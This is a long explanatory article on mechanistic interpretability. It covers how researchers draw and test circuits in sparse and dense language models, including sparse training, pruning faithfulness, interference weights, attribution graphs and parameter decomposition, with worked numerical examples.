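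To predict the closing quote, the attention head multiplies the last token's query, a single number, by the key at each token so far. It converts the products into shares that add up to 1, then uses these shares as weights to average the values. If the product is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, the opening quote's share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or 94%, so the average is almost entirely the value at that quote.

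The query is also a node, but none of the nine edges leads to it. It is a positive constant, which a bias can supply. A drawing that showed only the edges would leave out this part of the algorithm. (The circuit has 12 nodes because channels 985 and 460 each count twice, once where the neurons write to them and once where the head reads them.)

The published diagram has only nine edges, so Gao and colleagues could print each weight next to a multiplication sign and each bias as a number to add, instead of using line thickness. The weights range in absolute value from 0.1 to 4.0, and the biases are +0.2, +0.2 and +6. Positive numbers are red and negative ones are blue, the reverse of the colours in *Seeing is Believing*. A reader can tell a weight of −0.15 from one of −0.2 and compare both with a bias, which is hard to do with lines and discs.

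However, the nine weights and three biases aren't enough to recalculate everything. Tokens don't count as nodes, so the nine edges leave out the numbers that connect them to channels 205 and 207. They also leave out the numbers that connect channel 83 to the prediction. The average signals from the omitted nodes still enter the circuit and act as extra biases.

To test each circuit, Gao and colleagues fixed all the nodes outside it at their average values, and the model could still do the task. When they fixed only the circuit's nodes, the model did badly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the research, describes the nine connections as both sufficient and necessary.

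At least one node has the same meaning outside the task. On all kinds of training text, the head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked a clear example and that other nodes have several functions. The drawing also shows only one of neuron 863's four nonzero input weights.

### Counting brackets

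Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It has three steps:

1. The token for an open bracket writes to three channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into one "open bracket" signal.
2. This head's query is almost zero, so every token so far gets an equal share. The head's output is the average of the signal, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
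3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. A constant called an attention sink takes nearly all of this head's attention unless the depth is high enough. If it is, the head favours two closing brackets.

The circuit predicts two kinds of mistake. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.15:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
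|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, wrong |

As the first section described, the complete model closes too few brackets after a very long nested list. Gao and colleagues also put a stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed two brackets instead of one. The circuit therefore passes the hardest test, which is predicting behaviour on new inputs. But the edges alone wouldn't be enough for this prediction, because the attention sink, a kind of bias, sets the depth at which the answer changes.

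The drawing of this circuit leaves out much more than the drawing of the string circuit. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple:

| Circuit | Edges in the drawing | Edges attached to its components | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 9 | 41 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
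| Counting brackets | 4 | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | Not shown one by one | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The 1,217 edges belong to 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the simplified drawing omits. Gao and colleagues removed some of these parts by hand because they seemed redundant. For example, layer 3 adds to the depth channel in nearly the same pattern as layer 2, so they deleted layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate.

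To check this, they replaced layer 3's signal in the complete model with a linear function of layer 2's. The average prediction error rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the signal to zero, so layer 3 is mostly but not entirely redundant. They warn that merging nodes can hide superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and weights.

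Masks can also leave unnecessary edges in a drawing, because they remove nodes and not individual edges. If two nodes are both useful, any edge between them stays, even if it does nothing for the task. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal.

### Does the model really use the circuit?

Causal scrubbing, proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2022, is a stricter test of an explanation than mean ablation. It has two conditions:

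- If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, exchanging them should not affect performance.
- If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value the node takes on the training text should not affect performance.

The sparse circuits don't fully meet either condition. Gao and colleagues tried to meet the first by limiting each node to two values, one high and one low. This often worked, but not for every task. One node in the bracket circuit needs three values to distinguish text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, as discussed earlier.

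They argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable test. Fixing many nodes at their averages can put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than help it. If so, the method would make circuits look larger than they are.

That argument is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but the masks come from a search for any combination that gives a low error, and such a search can find the rare combinations that help. One comment on Drori's post suggests that the search could remove important nodes whose effects cancel out.

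Drori showed that the search can find a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar error. A small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model does the task that way, or at all.

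Another test used phrases like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him", meaning Leo. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by using the first name, as intended, or by picking the opposite gender to the second name. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times. 77 runs reached the target error, but many of them produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender phrases. Drawings of these circuits would show a clear rule that the model doesn't rely on.

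Parts of the circuits also worked differently from the same parts of the complete model. In one case, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly. In another, a node that is positive for male names in the complete model was negative for female names in the circuit.

The normalisation step that contributes to self-repair may be partly responsible, because it amplifies the few nodes that remain. When Drori kept the amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender phrases in one model but worse in another, so fixing the amplification doesn't solve the whole problem.

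Drori replaced omitted signals with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they produced circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Drori stresses that these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The results are a good reason not to treat small circuits as evidence of understanding, but they are weaker evidence against the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the complete model's mistakes.

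The comment about cancelling nodes also suggests a harder test. Rather than removing all the omitted nodes at once, a second program would search for the combination of them that does the most harm when restored. A circuit that depends on a lucky set of removals should fail this test.

How researchers compare circuits also affects what they conclude. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared each circuit's ten highest-scoring attention heads.

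But many heads had equal scores, and the high overlap depended on a fixed rule for breaking ties; it fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule might choose the same heads in both models because of how the heads are numbered. Anyone who says that two drawings show the same circuit therefore has to explain what was compared and how.

### Explaining one edge at a time

A circuit explains what an edge does in one task, but the same edge may have other functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write up to 100 candidate rules, such as that the current token is "import" or "from".

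They then tested the best rule on new text. They counted the rule as reliable if it applied to no more than half of all tokens, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that had a reliable rule over ten samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
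|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The share of weights with a reliable rule was over six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had such a rule. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual edges easier to explain, but most of the edges in these models still have no short explanation.

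The true share may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, well below the passing score of 0.75. The current token is not enough here because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

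These descriptions can be more detailed than a label on a node. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights matter in different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a weight matrix break up those blocks. One widely used chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the circuits that multiply solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Many neurons also stop responding during training, which wastes more computation.

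A forum post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that training sparse networks has "a terrible cost", but argues that exact zeros are still the most straightforward way to be sure that features interact sparsely, without the interference weights that superposition produces. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train leading models this way, but they hope to build a fully explained model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

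Gao and colleagues study an ordinary dense model by training a sparse model alongside it and connecting the two with "bridges". At each layer, a bridge converts the dense model's signals into the sparse model's, and back. Training rewards accurate conversions. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model runs the first layers and the other runs the rest, for matching the dense model's predictions.

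In one experiment, both models received a string that began with a double quote. The researchers calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quote were single, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

Gao and colleagues did the same with a channel that helps the model decide whether a line should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose too, but less steeply. These results suggest that the dense model has similar signals and uses them similarly. However, the researchers chose both channels by hand, and they had trained the models to correspond. The experiments also don't show that the dense model computes these signals through the same edges.

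Further training can also make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with the attention connections of GPT-2 and compares the result with the original. The two models' most important heads for a task partly match, and their attention patterns overlap only modestly, though more than chance would predict. The paper presents this partial overlap as an expected result of reorganising the computation into simpler paths. A drawing of the sparse version is therefore only a rough guide to how the original model works.

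## Can the edges of a language model be drawn?

Almost every weight in an ordinary language model is nonzero, so a complete drawing of one would have a line for almost every possible connection. The neurons also make poor nodes because superposition can cause one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. A line between two such neurons then mixes several connections.

Many researchers therefore look for better nodes first. They train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often represents something recognisable, such as Chinese text. But the edges between features can still be hard to read.

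### Five features in two channels

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study networks that compress their features into fewer channels and then try to restore them. They call the work preliminary, but the basic effect is easy to check by hand. In one of their networks, training left the features 72 or 144 degrees apart, like arrows from the center of a pentagon to its corners.

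Suppose five such arrows, each of length 1, share two channels. The weight from one feature to another is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The network contains only ten separate weights, two per feature, but a drawing of its features needs 25 edges:

| Connection | Edges | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From a feature to itself | 5 | 1 |
| To a feature 72 degrees away | 10 | 0.31 |
| To a feature 144 degrees away | 10 | −0.81 |

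The network's task is to copy each feature, so only the five edges of weight 1 are useful. The other 20 are interference weights, and half of them are nearly as thick as the useful edges.

A bias can hide this interference. Give each output a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, its output is 0.69 and all the others are 0. (Multiplying all the weights and biases by 1.45 would bring the output up to 1.)

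The trick fails when features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both on. Each gets a total of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both outputs are 0. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so its output is on even though the feature is absent. Such errors matter little if the features rarely occur together.

Interference weights therefore affect the output. A drawing that omits them may show more clearly what training favoured, but it represents the network's computation less accurately.

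In a network with 100 features in 20 channels, only the useful weights agreed between two training runs with different random starts; the interference weights differed. The useful weights were also clearly positive, so a reader could pick them out. But in a more realistic version, where features had to influence other features instead of just being copied, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no threshold for drawing edges could have separated them.

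### Sorting the weights of a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a single layer of attention and neurons, and no biases. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features, then multiplied out the weight matrices to get a "virtual weight" for every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

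They measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions change without it. Its helpfulness is the average rise in prediction error when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For an edge that leads directly to a possible next token,

effectiveness = ½ × w² × the average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where w is the weight, s is the signal from the source, and p is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose s is always 1. An edge of weight 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while an edge of weight 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has 0.02. The thinner edge is 100 times as effective, because the thicker one pushes toward a token that is never a serious candidate.

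The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E", but the direct edge with the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the edge changes a prediction, it makes that prediction worse. Other paths keep the probability of "utions" low, and the edge is about a thousandth as effective as the best edges from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the edges by effectiveness instead of weight, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place.

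Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Some large weights made sense, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide than size, but only at the extremes. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, the least effective hardly mattered, and those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful.

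The largest positive edges into one feature, which responds to line breaks in code, could mislead a reader into thinking that position in the text decides when it turns on. These edges come from positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two influences nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. In a model without biases, these thick edges together amount to little more than a bias. The informative edges are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which keep the feature off when the current token isn't a line break.

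Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the prediction error on new text. The original model's error was 3.38.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

This is good evidence that most of the edges aren't needed, but even after the deepest cut, about 50 million remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A better way of ranking the weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had positive average helpfulness, and preserving 99% of the total helpfulness would require 13.6% of the weights. Turner and colleagues conclude that a readable drawing of this model would need different nodes.

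### One prompt at a time

The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* avoid much of this problem by showing a single prompt. Two features that are never active together can't have an edge between them in such a graph, however large the weight. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, build a graph in five steps:

1. They train replacement features to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
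2. They run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values for this prompt. Each feature's total then becomes a plain sum of signals from earlier nodes.
4. They calculate each edge as the source's activity times the weight that connects it to the target. This is the edge's contribution, so the edges into a feature add up to its total.
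5. They prune the graph until people can read it.

The replacement features don't reproduce the neurons perfectly. To make the graph match the original model's output, the method adds the missing part of each layer's output as an "error node". These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their signals come from. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware written in garbled text, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

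The other nodes are tokens, features and outputs, so there are no nodes for biases. Each feature has a threshold, which partly acts as a bias. A feature passes on its total input unchanged if it is above the threshold, and otherwise outputs 0. As in a drawing without biases, a reader can't tell from the edges alone whether removing one would turn the feature off.

### How much does the pruned graph keep?

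Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose among them, the pruning program takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the sum for all the edges into the same node. It then adds up the strength of every path to the output. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along paths of all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q. P gets half of its input from a token and half from an error node, while Q gets all of its input from the token. The token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

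By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. One weakness is that absolute values hide cancellation between positive and negative influences, as they do in Garson's formula.

Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four settings for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. "Completeness" measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, counting error nodes and pruned nodes as missing.

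| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They report that cutting the number of nodes tenfold generally reduces completeness by about 20%. Completeness is a share of estimated influence, not a measure of how often the pruned graph would give the right answer, and nobody runs that graph as a model. A harsher test replaces all the neurons with features and leaves out the error correction. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time under this test.

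The graphs predict the effects of some interventions. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues turned off each feature and measured the change in later ones. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. But when they disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the two responses were similar one layer later and diverged over the following layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

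Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to particular words. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

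### From one prompt to all prompts

The edges of an attribution graph show how much features contribute to one another on a particular prompt, so an edge can disappear when the prompt changes. A missing edge therefore doesn't mean that the features are unconnected.

A connection can affect the model's response to a prompt and still be missing from the attribution graph, because these graphs normally show only active features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. This suppression helps to explain why the model answers, but the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph leaves them out.

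Virtual weights apply to every prompt, but they reintroduce interference. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They tried to filter these out by multiplying each virtual weight by the source feature's average activity, with tokens counted more heavily when the target feature was more active. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source's average is 20.

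More of the top connections made sense after this adjustment, but it misses some important negative edges. If one feature always prevents another from turning on, the two are never active together, so the adjustment gives the edge between them a strength of zero.

Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit addition problems worked better, and most of the virtual weights between them were interpretable. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 had positive edges to features for answers ending in 5. It is therefore possible to draw weights that hold for many prompts when the task is narrow, at least for connections that don't pass through attention.

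### Finding a circuit by cutting edges

Another approach keeps the model's own parts as nodes and searches for the edges needed for one task. The nodes are usually attention heads and whole layers of neurons, and an edge means that one part receives another's output. Such an edge carries many numbers and has no single weight.

Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with a program called ACDC. It tests each edge by replacing its signal with the one from an altered prompt, and deletes the edge if the result changes by less than a set amount. For the two-name sentences that Li and Janson used, the altered prompt might contain different names. Testing millions of edges this way is slow. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from slopes, but it does not account for how the effect of one edge depends on the others.

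Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, let training choose the edges, much as Gao and colleagues' masks choose nodes. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the receiving part gets

z × the normal signal + (1 − z) × the signal from the altered prompt

Training adjusts the z's to keep the output close to the full model's while removing as many edges as possible. At the end, the program rounds each z to 0 or 1.

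The researchers compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using separate examples to find the circuits and to test them. They measured faithfulness by the difference between the circuit's predicted probabilities and the full model's. On the names task with 30 sentence patterns, their circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's with 2.65 times fewer edges. On a version with only one pattern, the advantage appeared only in very sparse circuits. Their method also recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions, so the researchers knew the correct wiring in advance.

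Bhaskar and colleagues then used their pruning method to study how CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges, evaluates logical expressions. About 1,500 edges, or 0.04% of the total, were enough to match the model's performance. They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. The two shared 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges, and each worked fairly well on the other's prompts.

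A graph with 1,500 edges is small enough to draw, but its lines show only which parts communicate, not what the signals mean or which rule the parts apply. The nodes may also be too coarse. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends the search to single neurons and reports that many neurons inside supposedly important parts are irrelevant to the task. Its circuits were smaller than those from earlier methods and performed the tasks equally well.

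### Several circuits can pass the same test

If two circuits are equally faithful but one has 2.65 times as many edges, we can't use faithfulness to tell which of them is the model's circuit. Méloux and colleagues made this objection more generally in 2025, arguing that several different circuits in one network can pass the same tests, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is the right explanation.

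Suppose a node has three inputs, each edge contributes 2, and the bias is −3. The total is 3, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Any two edges give a total of 1, so the output is still "yes". A search for the smallest circuit could therefore return any of three drawings, each with two edges. None of them shows that the network needs two of its three inputs and that any two will do.

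One reply is that these circuits don't compete, because each is part of a larger mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if it isn't strictly necessary for the output, particularly when several work in parallel. On this view, the drawing should include all three edges, with a note that one is spare. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the search for the smallest circuit.

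Researchers can also make the test stricter by comparing totals instead of answers. This would reject all three small circuits, since each gives 1 where the full network gives 3. The comparison works less well if the output is saturated.

Tests can also be stricter about the omitted edges. Most tests remove them all at once, which can hide edges whose effects cancel. The harder test from the previous section, a search for the most harmful combination to restore, would expose them. A circuit that passes it is much less likely to be an accident of the search that found it. But even a stricter test can't reduce a redundant network to a single smallest circuit. In the example with three inputs, any two edges give the answer "yes" whether or not the third is present.

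### Splitting the weights into different pieces

The nodes can also be pieces of the weight matrices, as in parameter decomposition, rather than features or attention heads. Braun and colleagues introduced this method in 2025, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. In both versions, the pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and each input should need as few pieces as possible.

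Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary drawing would have two thick lines for the weights of 3 and two thin ones for the weights of 1. The same table is also the sum of two simpler operations. One adds the inputs and sends twice the sum to both outputs. The other subtracts x₂ from x₁ and sends the result to output 1 and its negative to output 2. If the inputs are always either equal or opposite, only one operation contributes to the outputs in each example, although all four lines are used. Each line mixes both operations, since 3 is 2 + 1 and 1 is 2 − 1.

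Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As in the example, each piece reads one weighted sum and writes one pattern. A second network estimates each piece's importance, from 0 to 1, at each position in the text. Training then scales the unimportant pieces by different amounts and penalises any change in the output. Some of these amounts are random and others come from an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging combination, so the search for pieces includes the stricter test.

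The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. When the researchers varied the limit on the number of pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed around 6,500 to 7,000 (counted slightly differently). With replacement features, the number in use rose almost in proportion to the limit. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model more than the method's settings, though it doesn't prove that the decomposition is unique.

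Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that error after roughly a tenth of its training, so the omitted pieces contain much of what it learned later. The decomposition held up under a brief adversarial search, but a search of 160 steps found combinations that ruined the output.

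For single prompts, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs with pieces of weight matrices as the nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the graph for this prediction with and without the adversary, and then tested both versions:

| Treatment of the omitted pieces | Graph with 150 pieces (adversary used) | Graph with 6 pieces (no adversary) |
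|---|---|---|
| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Scaled by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Scaled by the adversary | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Each number is the probability of "her". The six-piece graph does very well on the usual test. It gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, and it still works if "lady" replaces "princess". But some combination of the omitted pieces can destroy the prediction, so they aren't irrelevant. The larger graph is much more robust, but its probability still drops to 0.443, so it is incomplete too.

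The small graph seems to be right about the paths it includes. Its two paths are almost the same as the two strongest in the larger graph. One carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and through the other, the verb makes a pronoun more likely. Removing a central piece of the first path from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". But the blank space around the graph's six pieces doesn't mean that the rest of the model is unused.

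A piece can also span several parts of the model. In one layer, a pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing one of the pair weakened this attention in all of those heads. A drawing with one node per head would split this operation among several nodes.

The edges are less certain than the nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate them from slopes on a single prompt, and they acknowledge that these can be unrepresentative when attention is saturated. The method also needs pieces to be inactive some of the time. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses them at every position of every prompt.
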